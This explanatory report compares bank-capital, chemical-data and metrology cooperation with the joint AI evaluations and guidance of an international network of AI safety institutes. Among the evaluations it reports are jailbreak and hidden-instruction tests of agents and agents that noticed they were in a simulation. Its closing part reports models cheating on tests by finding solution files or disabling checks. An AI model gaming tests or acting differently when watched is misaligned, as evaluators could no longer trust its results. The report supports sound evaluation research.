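A more recent dispute concerns the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, which sets capital requirements for potential losses on the bonds, shares and derivatives that banks trade. The Basel Committee published the revised standard in 2019. EU legislators wrote it into law but let the Commission postpone or soften the rules if other major jurisdictions departed from the standard.

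US regulators first tried to complete the Basel reforms in 2023 and met a "significant backlash", according to the law firm Debevoise (2026). They tried again in March 2026 with a package that would lower capital requirements for banks of all sizes (ABA Banking Journal, *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements*, 2026). Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) noted in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the package had no deadline, which made it hard for banks' risk teams to secure resources to prepare.

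The European Commission had already postponed the trading rules to January 2027, as announced in its *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year the market risk prudential* (2025). In June 2026 it adopted a further measure for 2027 to 2029. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) calls this a delay, but MLex's *Bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules put forward by EU Commission* (2026) describes a multiplier that lets each bank cancel the increase in its capital requirement. If the new rules raised a bank's requirement from €100 million to €140 million, a multiplier of about 0.71 would bring it back to €100 million. The European Parliament and EU governments had three months to object and could ask for three more.

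According to Reuters, the Commission wanted to see what the United States and Britain would do before putting European banks at a disadvantage. This resembles the stag hunt, in which each side will be careful only if it expects the other to be. Everyone may prefer that all banks hold more capital, but a government that goes first can lose business to its rivals. By December 2026 the Commission was still working on longer-term changes, and Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, reported that banks wanted the rules to give them more credit for spreading their risks.

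Peer review may produce more bad grades here. Under the handbook, temporary relief that is not in the Basel standards counts as a deviation. Reviewers will measure its effect as of 1 January 2028, when the EU's multiplier is due to apply. A jurisdiction that has not published all its final rules by that date will be graded non-compliant by default until it does. The committee adopted the handbook in November 2025, and the Commission went ahead with the multiplier seven months later.

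American bankers have a different complaint, that reviewers might mark their country down over technical differences even where its rules are stricter. One of the reforms limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own risk models. The bank's risk-weighted total must be at least 72.5% of what a standard method gives. ABA Banking Journal (2025) expected US regulators to require the full 100%, and argued that reviewers should give credit for stricter rules. Under the handbook, reviewers should put substance ahead of wording, which partly answers the complaint, but they may not let stricter rules make up for weaker ones. This restriction makes sense because a country might be strict on mortgages and lax on derivatives, and a bank that mostly trades derivatives would benefit from the lax rules without being held back by the strict ones.

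### When countries must accept each other's tests

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a treaty organisation of mostly rich countries, instead legally requires its members to accept one another's safety data from tests of industrial chemicals and pesticides.

The system, called Mutual Acceptance of Data, dates from a 1981 decision by the OECD's council. According to the Government of Canada, the council recommended that members use the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice, which cover areas including record-keeping and quality checks. It then decided that when a laboratory in one member country follows both, other members must accept its data. In 1989 the council limited this duty to data from countries that inspect their laboratories and audit their studies.

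The OECD estimates the savings at about €309 million a year across its 38 members and seven other participating countries. According to APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*, a 2019 analysis estimated the savings mainly from the repeat tests that companies avoided. The exact amount is uncertain because nobody can observe how many tests companies would have repeated without the system. The system also reduces the number of animal experiments.

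The legal duty to accept foreign data matters because a company has to choose its test before it applies to sell the product. Suppose a company runs a €1 million pesticide study in one country and plans to sell there and in nine others. If the regulators in those nine countries have no such duty and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing the data, the probability that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9^9, or about 61%. The company would then have to repeat the study or stay out of that market. A binding rule removes most of this risk and gives laboratories everywhere a reason to use the common method.

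The duty is also narrow, because a government has to accept the data but can still decide that the chemical is too dangerous to sell. Of the four things a body might align, the OECD binds its members on the test method and leaves the threshold and the action to them. That probably helps explain why they agreed to be bound. The Basel standards go further by setting how much capital a bank must hold, and governments have been much more willing to depart from them.

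### Copying these models for AI

Several people have proposed a national regulator for AI similar to the FDA. The law scholar Andrew Tutt suggested "an FDA for algorithms" in 2017, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the US Senate in 2023 that AI systems needed an FDA-like safety review before wide release. In medicine, ICH came later, when several countries already had strong regulators whose demands conflicted.

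Financial regulation has also inspired proposals for governing AI. In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, called for a "Geotechnology Stability Board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators including the Basel Committee. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies, borrowing from bodies in aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. Like Basel's reviewers, it would check whether each country's oversight met an international standard. Countries could also ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, which would be a much stronger sanction than a bad grade from Basel's reviewers.

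Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review such proposals and recommend a treaty instead. The treaty would require audits for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and a network of AI safety institutes could halt development if the risks were unacceptable. They note that many researchers consider the existing voluntary commitments and broad principles insufficient. Europe's behaviour on bank capital supports that view for rules that cost a country business. However, a treaty would need agreement from the same governments that are reluctant to move first.

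The comparison with medicines and banking is limited because ICH and the Basel Committee align agencies that can already tell companies what to do. When the FDA adopts a test, drug companies run it. Most public institutes that evaluate AI models have no such authority, though the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission some. If ten institutes agreed on a virology test, a developer could still decline to run it or to give them access. An agreement could make the institutes' own work more consistent without giving them control over what happens to a model.

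The science of AI testing is also less mature. ICH could settle on nine months because regulators had years of animal studies to compare. Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to make AI evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that UK AISI has said such evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering biology questions is different from helping a novice make a weapon. A failed test is reassuring only if the testers did a good job of drawing out what the model can do. Righetti suggests starting from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial with non-experts, and designing practical tests from there.

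Slowness is another obstacle. The agreement on non-rodent studies came seven years after the one on rodent studies, and a single Basel review takes about a year. AI developers release new models every few months, which is another reason to agree on lasting rules rather than particular questions.

Some of the methods could still work without legal power. Like chemical regulators, institutes could promise to accept one another's results if the tester followed an agreed protocol and let others inspect its records. A developer that already cooperates with several institutes would then have fewer tests to repeat. That incentive would be weaker than in chemicals, where the tests are compulsory.

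Peer review may be easier to copy. A panel could grade each part of a developer's published test report, let the developer correct omissions before a deadline, and publish the grades with the developer's reply. The STREAM checklist for biological tests already supplies some of the criteria. But Basel's reviewers can demand data from supervisors who have agreed to take part, while an AI panel working from published reports would see only what the developer chose to disclose. The panel could lower the grade for missing information, much as Basel's reviewers will mark a country non-compliant if its final rules are missing.

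## Testing the same system in several laboratories: from measurement institutes to AI joint tests

Chemical regulators accept one another's safety data partly because inspectors have checked the laboratories' procedures. National measurement institutes, which maintain their countries' most accurate standards for quantities such as mass, length and voltage, check results more directly. Several institutes measure the same object and compare their answers, which is called an interlaboratory comparison. Since 2024, public institutes that evaluate AI have tried something similar by running shared tests on the same models.

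### How measurement institutes check one another

Suppose a German manufacturer sells precision weights to Japan with a certificate from Germany's national measurement institute. The buyer needs to know whether Japan's institute would have found the same mass. In October 1999 the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM, its French initials) established a mutual recognition arrangement to settle such questions. The committee gets its authority from a treaty, the Metre Convention of 1875, but the directors of the national institutes sign the arrangement, according to NSAI's *The essential points of the BIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)*. The first signatories were institutes from 38 countries and two international organisations, according to AIST's *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*.

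The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps the results in a public database. By November 2026, the arrangement had 262 participants and the database listed 1,290 key comparisons, which cover the most important techniques in each field. BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities* gives the current totals.

In a typical comparison, one institute acts as the pilot and sends a stable object, such as a steel weight, to each participant in turn. Each participant measures the object with its own equipment and reports a value and an uncertainty. It calculates the uncertainty from all the sources of error it knows about, such as the balance and the density of the air. The pilot measures the object again to check that it has not changed.

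Participants submit their results before seeing anyone else's. If a result looks odd, the pilot asks that institute to check for numerical errors, but does not reveal how far off the result is or in which direction. If the institute finds no error, its result stands.

The pilot then calculates a reference value, often an average that gives more weight to results with smaller uncertainties. The difference between an institute's result and the reference value, together with its uncertainty, is the institute's degree of equivalence. BIPM's *CCM KC Report Template* recommends plotting these differences with 95% error bars. A bar that reaches the reference line suggests that the institute judged its accuracy realistically. Regional groups can run follow-up comparisons linked to the same reference value, which lets more institutes take part without repeating the original exercise. Occasionally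 the experts decide that no reference value is appropriate. According to BIPM, they then publish only the differences between pairs of institutes.

These comparisons give institutes grounds to recognise one another's certificates. BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023) adds the aim of giving governments a secure technical basis for wider agreements on trade and regulation. A review, CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group* (2016), called the arrangement a great success "by any measure" but noted that the comparisons, the checking of institutes' claims and the database all required significant resources.

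### When two results disagree

Let x1 and x2 be two laboratories' results, and U1 and U2 their expanded uncertainties. An expanded uncertainty is usually twice the standard uncertainty, so a laboratory expects the true value to lie within U of its result about 95% of the time. The usual measure of disagreement is

E = |x1 − x2| / √(U1² + U2²).

The denominator is the expanded uncertainty of the difference between the two results. It is smaller than U1 + U2 because independent errors sometimes cancel. If E is above 1, the laboratories disagree by more than their stated uncertainties can easily explain. This happens only about one time in twenty when both laboratories have judged their uncertainties correctly.

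In a recent comparison of one-kilogram standards, BIPM achieved a standard uncertainty of 36 micrograms, or an expanded uncertainty of 72 micrograms. If a second laboratory achieved the same uncertainty, the two results would count as disagreeing only if they differed by more than 102 micrograms, about one part in ten million.

A laboratory can always lower E by claiming a larger uncertainty. Publication discourages this, because customers can see that the laboratory's measurements are vague.

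The same formula works for AI evaluations. Suppose two evaluators each test the same model on 200 items, and one reports 62% while the other reports 48%. The standard uncertainty of a score p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 3.4 and 3.5 percentage points. Doubling these gives expanded uncertainties of about 7 points each, so E is 14/√(7² + 7²), or about 1.4. Sampling error alone does not explain the gap, so the evaluators should compare their protocols and model versions to find the cause.

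This calculation assumes that each evaluator drew its own 200 items from a larger pool. If both used the same items, their errors are correlated, since an unusually hard set would lower both scores. In that case they should use a paired test, which looks only at the items on which their results differed. Let b be the number of items the model solved only for the first evaluator and c the number it solved only for the second. If the two set-ups were equally good, each of these items would be like a coin toss, and b − c would have a standard deviation of √(b + c). The equivalent of E is therefore |b − c| / (2√(b + c)).

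In the example, the first evaluator's model solved 28 more items. If b is 32 and c is 4, the paired figure is 28/12, or 2.3, which is much stronger evidence of a real difference than 1.4. Pairing matters even more for small gaps. If the scores were 62% and 57%, with b = 12 and c = 2, the ordinary formula would give 0.5, which suggests agreement, but the paired one would give 1.3. Evaluators can make this check only if they share results item by item.

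Neither version detects an error that both evaluators share, such as a poor prompt.

### The Network's pilot test

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that they signed a mission statement and reviewed their first joint test at the launch.

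In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name dropped "safety", as the British and American institutes had done with their own names earlier that year. Members describe the Network's purpose differently. The British announcement emphasised public trust in AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced the members' first joint guidance on automated evaluations and said that American participation was meant to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

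The pilot test was closest in form to a measurement comparison. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model, Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test with some unanswerable questions that tempt a model to invent an answer. The institutes knew that leading models already scored near the top on these tests, but they wanted to study the process of testing rather than learn anything new about the model. They ran the tests on two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot, and their experts met weekly. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores, in per cent:

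| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 | Approach to SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, yet their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the model's answers together and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after they fixed these problems.

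The ± figures match one standard uncertainty for a test with GSM8K's 1,319 questions, so they need doubling before they go into the formula. For the British and American scores, E is 1.6/√(1.2² + 1.0²), or about 1.0, which is borderline. Singapore gave no uncertainty, but on a test of this size its first score would have had an expanded uncertainty of about 1.7 points. Against the American score, that gives an E of about 3.3, so anyone using the formula would have seen the problem before opening the logs.

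On SQuAD2.0, E for the British and American scores is about 9, although neither institute made a mistake. They deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the prompts mattered, and the Americans spent extra time improving theirs. Laboratories comparing weights agree on what mass is, but these institutes measured different things. One measured how well the model reads when given basic instructions, and the other measured how well it reads after a tester has worked on the prompt. Both are reasonable measurements, but the parties to an agreement would have to specify which one they mean.

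The United States also ran a general-knowledge test, MMMLU, in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But all the worked examples were in English, which may have lowered the scores in other languages.

The members concluded that testers should write down their methods before they start and report how the score changes with the amount of effort put into the prompt.

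### Ten languages and one main laboratory

The second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, had one part on languages and another on cybersecurity. Singapore and Japan led the language part, which examined whether models' safeguards work outside English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), two models with downloadable weights, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Members translated 699 prompts, which produced more than 6,000 new ones. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking.

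Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and institutes with speakers of the language then marked the same answers by hand. The human markers found one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, and the safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking.

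The AI judge's reliability varied by language. It disagreed with the human markers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Its most common error was to accept answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, human markers found 81 of the first model's answers unacceptable, and the judge flagged 41 of them. For the second model, it flagged 11 of 30. A tester relying on the judge would have put the first model's failure rate at 10% instead of 20%, and using more prompts would not have corrected the error. A measurement institute would have to include such an error in its stated uncertainty, but the formula for sampling error leaves it out.

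Japan independently reran the tests in Japanese, and Australia did so in Mandarin. They kept Singapore's settings but ran the models on slightly different computing set-ups to find out whether that affected the results. These reruns were the only part of the language test that could show whether a second laboratory would get the same results. But neither the executive summary nor the methodological findings report how far the reruns differed from Singapore's results. The main findings come from a single run in each language, after Singapore had repeated some of the English and Japanese tests and judged the results consistent enough.

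Translation also complicates comparisons between languages because it changes the test. In one Malay prompt, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to copy it, which sounds innocent. A Canadian marker noted that a Cantonese prompt about *The Waste Land* no longer described a copyright violation in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's work has been out of copyright since 2016. The models often answered in the wrong language too, and one replied to over 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. Markers also had different standards. When the models gave similar accounts in French and English of how someone might disable copyright protection, the French marker considered the answer detailed enough to be harmful, but the English marker did not object. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, so the markers'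 standards were probably not the main cause.

Many languages had only one marker. The Japanese team noted that its markers could see the AI judge's verdicts while they worked. This might have made the judge look more accurate than it was.

Britain led the cybersecurity part. It tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, in English and Korean, and on a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts. Ten attempts at each item produced 800 samples for Cybench and 130,000 for the French benchmark. Members had agreed on prompts and settings in advance, and they all read the logs in Inspect. According to *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), this saved much of the time they might otherwise have spent reconciling their results, as they had in the pilot. But only Britain ran the benchmarks, so there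 was no second set of scores to compare.

### Testing agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out with tools such as e-mail or a file system. Every member except the United States took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest the Network had run.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, dropping Cantonese and Malay from the earlier list and adding Hindi. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent requests that either involved a file or web page with a hidden malicious instruction or were vague enough that a careless agent might send private data to the wrong person. The larger agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23%, though these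 figures again come from single runs.

With 156 tasks, a score near 50% has an expanded uncertainty of about 8 points. By the ordinary formula, two languages would have to differ by about 11 points before E passed 1, though a paired comparison could detect smaller differences. It was also hard to replace human markers with AI judges. This time the organisers kept the AI judges' verdicts out of the markers' main worksheet. The better judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili across most types of task. Even with shared data, Canada's chapter puts the larger agent's overall score in English at 57.1% and France's puts it at 60%, perhaps because the two countries handled unmarkable tasks differently.

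A safe result did not always mean that the agent had good judgement. Canada's team found that agents sometimes failed to carry out harmful instructions in Farsi because they could not use the translated tools. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks. A few agents also seemed to realise they were in a simulation. One carried out a task involving a fake identity while advising the user to use such simulations responsibly.

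Britain led the cybersecurity part and ran the tests along with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They gave two models the 40 Cybench exercises and 79 easier ones from a set called Intercode. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per exercise, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the same tools. Each institute then changed some settings while keeping the others fixed.

The choice of benchmark mattered most. With standard prompts, the two models solved about 68% and 57% of Intercode but only about 11% and 8% of Cybench. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, partly because the models found ways around the missing tool. Estimates of the success rate became steadier over the first five attempts, and five more made little difference. The models solved almost no extra exercises when the token limit was doubled, but Seah and colleagues warned that more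 capable models might behave differently. The later tests by UK AISI and Irregular confirmed this.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. In the statistical analysis, Model E got worse at higher temperatures while Model F stayed steady, but the list of key findings reverses the two. A reader who relied only on the list's advice would adjust the wrong model.

The testers also found faults in the test. The instructions for one exercise had the wrong name for a file, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. The Intercode logs showed signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A stronger model might have worked around many of these faults, but they may still have made both models look less capable than they were.

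### How the joint tests compare with metrology

The table sets the three exercises against the main steps of a key comparison.

| Step in a key comparison | Pilot, 2024 | Languages and cybersecurity, early 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several institutes measure the same thing | Yes, three did | In two of the ten languages | Yes for cybersecurity; mostly one institute for fraud and leaks |
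| Each result has a stated uncertainty | British and American scores only | Not for the average scores | In the cybersecurity analysis |
| Participants submit results blind | No, they worked together throughout | No | No |
| The report shows differences between institutes | Yes | Not in the main findings | Cybersecurity results are by model and setting, not by institute |

By this standard, the Network went backwards in one respect. Its simplest exercise, with three institutes and two outdated benchmarks, showed most clearly how far testers disagree. The later exercises were more ambitious and covered more realistic dangers, but the institutes mostly divided the work instead of repeating it. That was a sensible way to learn about translation, AI judges and agents, and the organisers never claimed to be certifying anyone. They said nobody should take the second exercise's results as a sign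 that a system was safe or unsafe to release. But governments cannot use the exercises to decide whether to trust a result from another country's institute, as they can with the measurement arrangement.

Working in the open also has advantages over blind submission at this stage. When the institutes found Singapore's parsing problem together, all of them learned to avoid it. The pilot's report kept the original 89.9% next to the corrected score, so readers can still see the gap. Institutes could get the benefits of both approaches by submitting their first results blind and then sharing the logs.

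The reference value is harder to copy. Averaging makes sense for a weight because laboratories are about as likely to overestimate as to underestimate. When testers measure a dangerous capability, most elicitation mistakes lower the score. If the American institute could get 82.7% from a model, the British institute's 73.3% is no reason to lower the estimate to about 78%. A better reference for dangerous capabilities would be the highest score that another institute can reproduce, provided the model had not seen the answers in training. When testers want to know how a model behaves in ordinary use, they could publish the differences between pairs of institutes' results, as measurement institutes do in exceptional cases.

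The short life of AI models is a second apparent obstacle, but a less serious one. A steel weight lasts for decades, while AI companies replace their models within months, so an agreed score for Llama 3.1 would soon be of little interest. But measurement institutes run comparisons to find out whether laboratories are competent, not to learn the mass of a particular weight. Institutes that get matching results on an old, freely available model have shown that they can follow the same protocol, and that evidence remains useful when one of them later tests a secret new model alone. The experience with token limits suggests that institutes would need to repeat the comparison as methods changed.

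An AI comparison could therefore have two rounds. In the first, each institute would run an identical protocol on a fixed copy of a model and submit its result for each test item, to expose mistakes and unclear instructions. In the second, each would use the prompts and tools it thought best, within an agreed budget, and the spread of scores would show how much they depend on the tester's skill. In the pilot, the GSM8K test partly resembled the first round and the SQuAD2.0 test partly resembled the second.

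### Who ran the models

An institute that translates prompts or marks answers has contributed to a joint test, but has not shown that it could run the test itself. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each member did in the three exercises, alongside twelve African evaluation projects. They separate control over the design of an evaluation from control over what it runs on, including computing power and access to models. Their counts, with the cybersecurity parts included, are as follows:

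| Member | Exercises led, wholly or partly | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 |

In every exercise the lead institutes ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers in the second exercise. In the third, it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them within its own framework. Three other members that did not lead the third exercise also contributed substantially to its design, and all three ran models.

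Lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, since Canada also has no documented model runs. Canada handled Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu in the second exercise, wrote up the Farsi results in the third and helped to analyse the hacking logs. Adan and colleagues conclude that who gets to run models depends on how the Network organises joint testing as well as on national income. They recommend that each participant lead at least one part of the testing and get direct access to the models and computing power. They also recommend that participants be free to publish separately and to keep using the tests they helped to build.

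The study has important limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It relies on published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members'. "Not documented" means only that the reports do not mention a model run, so one may still have taken place. The reports also do not show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models or preferred to specialise. Three researchers coded the roles and settled their differences by discussion, but they published no statistical measure of how often they had agreed. The public record is also inconsistent about who led the third exercise. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* names Japan as one of the leaders, whereas Seah and colleagues name only Singapore and Britain.

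Adan and colleagues also note that Kenya has no documented right to rerun the agent tests. That would matter less for the language test, because Singapore published the prompts and both models are available to download. The main barriers to rerunning that test would be computing power and staff time. A measurement institute in this position can run a small comparison with one other institute and link it to a larger one. Kenya could, for example, rerun the Kiswahili prompts and compare its results item by item with Singapore's.

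Adan and colleagues searched for further exercises published up to October 2026 and found none after July 2025. Members may have tested models together without publishing the results. But the latest public evidence on whether these institutes can reproduce one another's work comes from tests of models that developers have since replaced with much more capable ones.

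## Written guidance on AI evaluation: what has been agreed and what is left out

Since its last published joint test, in July 2025, the Network has turned to written guidance. Its members met researchers and companies in San Diego in December 2025, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They have since published two non-binding texts: a list of eight points of consensus and five open questions in February 2026, and a longer guide to good practice that July.

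### Eight points and five questions

The points appear in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They fall into three groups.

| Stage | What members agreed evaluators should do |
|---|---|
| Planning | Decide what the evaluation is for. Choose whether to test the model at its best or as people would normally use it. Consider other languages and cultures, where safeguards may work differently. |
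| Running | Check quality, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited. Make results valid by estimating uncertainty and imitating real conditions of use. |
| Reporting | Explain methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Describe each evaluation separately, including its elicitation. Make the main findings clear to non-specialists. |

Developers would have to change their habits to follow the list, even though several of its points are hard to disagree with, such as the advice that evaluators should have a reason for testing. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three company reports on biological tests fully described its elicitation. The list also leaves evaluators a lot of freedom. They can comply by testing a model either at its best or in ordinary use, although the two approaches may produce very different scores.

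NIST calls the agreement a "preliminary consensus" and says it reflects many of the efforts of NIST's own AI centre. Neither the British nor the American account mentions a vote or an unresolved objection, so outsiders cannot tell whether all ten members backed every point or some merely did not object.

Members and companies left five questions open. The first was whether evaluators should use a risk model, a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. Officials would need one to draw conclusions about bioweapons from a virology score, but a general mathematics benchmark may not be designed with any particular harm in mind. The other four questions were what evaluators should do first when money and staff are short; how to test a complete AI system, such as a customer-service assistant with access to company records, rather than only the model inside it; how much to share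 about tests of dangerous abilities; and how flexible report templates should be.

The members already agree that templates help. The last question is how far evaluators may depart from them. A fixed template makes omissions obvious. One for the 2025 biology reports would have required human expert scores from Google and confidence intervals from OpenAI and Anthropic. But a form designed for multiple-choice questions would fit a hacking exercise badly. A template could instead have a short compulsory core covering the model version, number of attempts, elicitation and uncertainty, with separate sections for each kind of test.

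Three institutes have since offered their own answers, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute recommends that evaluators with few resources first ask which decision their work will inform and which results would change it. They can then use quick tests to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. Singapore's institute discusses how to test complete systems, including how to build realistic environments and measure both the result and how the system reached it.

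Canada's institute argues for openness by default in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry department, ISED. The paper proposes minimum disclosures that would let readers judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, let other evaluators repeat it. Evaluators would still withhold sensitive details, such as data sets on biological or cyber dangers and insights into jailbreaking. Other laboratories would often need those details to repeat the most important safety tests, so institutes would have to share them confidentially.

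None of the three papers is a joint position, and none takes up risk models or report templates.

### The July guide step by step

The Network completed *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guide is for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test models they did not develop.

The guide covers automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model marks the answers and no person judges each one. It deals mostly with capability tests, and only with tests that already exist. It does not cover how to write a new test or how to interpret the results. It also excludes:

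- red-teaming and other tests of safeguards, including automated checks of whether a model refuses harmful requests
- tests of AI agents, although the members say that many of the guide's practices apply to them too
- tests of propensity
- human uplift studies
- assessments that need specialists to judge whether a model can do professional work
- open-world evaluations, which give models long, messy tasks in real-world settings

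An evaluator first decides why to test and what to measure, which the Network calls the construct. If the aim is to compare how well two models understand laboratory work on viruses, "virology ability" would be too vague a construct. The ability to find the mistake in a written procedure is more precise. The evaluator should then state what this excludes, such as manual skill, and score distinct abilities separately. For example, if some questions include photographs, a low overall score might mean only that the model is bad at reading images.

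Next, the evaluator checks whether any existing benchmark measures the construct. The evaluator reads some of the questions, finds out how the scoring works, and considers whether the test is too easy or too hard to separate the models. The evaluator should also consider whether models may have seen the answers in training, and look for human scores that show what counts as a good result. The members warn that automation can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily mark. For example, a multiple-choice question about a failed experiment is easier to mark than a week of advice on how to rescue it.

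Under the guide, evaluators may vary prompts and settings between models when the aim is to find their best performance, so they should record each change and its effect. These records make differences between scores easier to explain, but do not remove them. The British and American institutes wrote different prompts for the pilot's reading test, and both would be acceptable under the guide if the institutes explained them. The members set no standard number of attempts and no minimum effort for elicitation, so two evaluators can follow all their advice and still produce scores that should not be compared directly.

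#### Separate questions for tuning and scoring

The guide is most specific about evaluators who improve their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. The members call this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly, whatever the prompt. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts on those questions and reports the best result can expect a score of about 63%, by luck alone. If the evaluator then runs the winning prompt on 50 new questions, the expected score is 50%.

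The members therefore suggest dividing a benchmark into three sets that share no questions. Evaluators would use two to five questions to explore the model's behaviour by hand, 70–80% of the questions to tune prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. The members call these percentages a rule of thumb, because the number of questions available for tuning usually matters more than the share, so an evaluator with a very large benchmark can tune on a much smaller percentage.

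The division makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator keeps 50 of 200 questions for the final score, a result near 50% has an expanded uncertainty of about 14 percentage points, compared with 7 for the full 200. Two evaluators who each drew their own 50 questions would have to differ by about 20 points for E, the measure of disagreement that measurement institutes use, to exceed 1. The problem would be worse for many agent tests, which have fewer tasks. The rule would leave only 8 to 12 of Cybench's 40 hacking exercises for the final score.

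Evaluators may also split the same benchmark differently, provided they document how. Their final scores would then come from different questions, so they could not make the paired comparison that reveals small differences between laboratories. A body that wanted comparable scores would have to specify the split too, and keep the final questions secret so that developers could not train on them.

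#### Logs, cheating and models that notice the test

Evaluators should keep full records of the model's inputs and outputs, and of how any AI judge marked the outputs. They should also record the model version, the code, the settings and the company that ran the model, because the same model can give noticeably different results when different companies run it. The institutes used such records to explain Singapore's low mathematics score in the pilot.

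The members suggest comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This can reveal a faulty set-up, but it is risky when testing for dangerous abilities. If the developer put little effort into elicitation, an evaluator who gets the same low score may wrongly conclude that the test is working well.

The guide describes a stronger safeguard, preregistration, as best practice, but only in its glossary. Evaluators would write, review and approve their planned experiments and draft reports before they start work with the model. This would make it harder to change the method after seeing an inconvenient score.

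Models can also score well without solving the task. They may search for answers online, find a solution file left in the test environment, or disable the check they are about to fail. The members recommend switching off internet access where the test does not need it, isolating the environment carefully, using another AI model to search transcripts for cheating, and having people check a sample of that model's verdicts. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute reported two days before the guide's release that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

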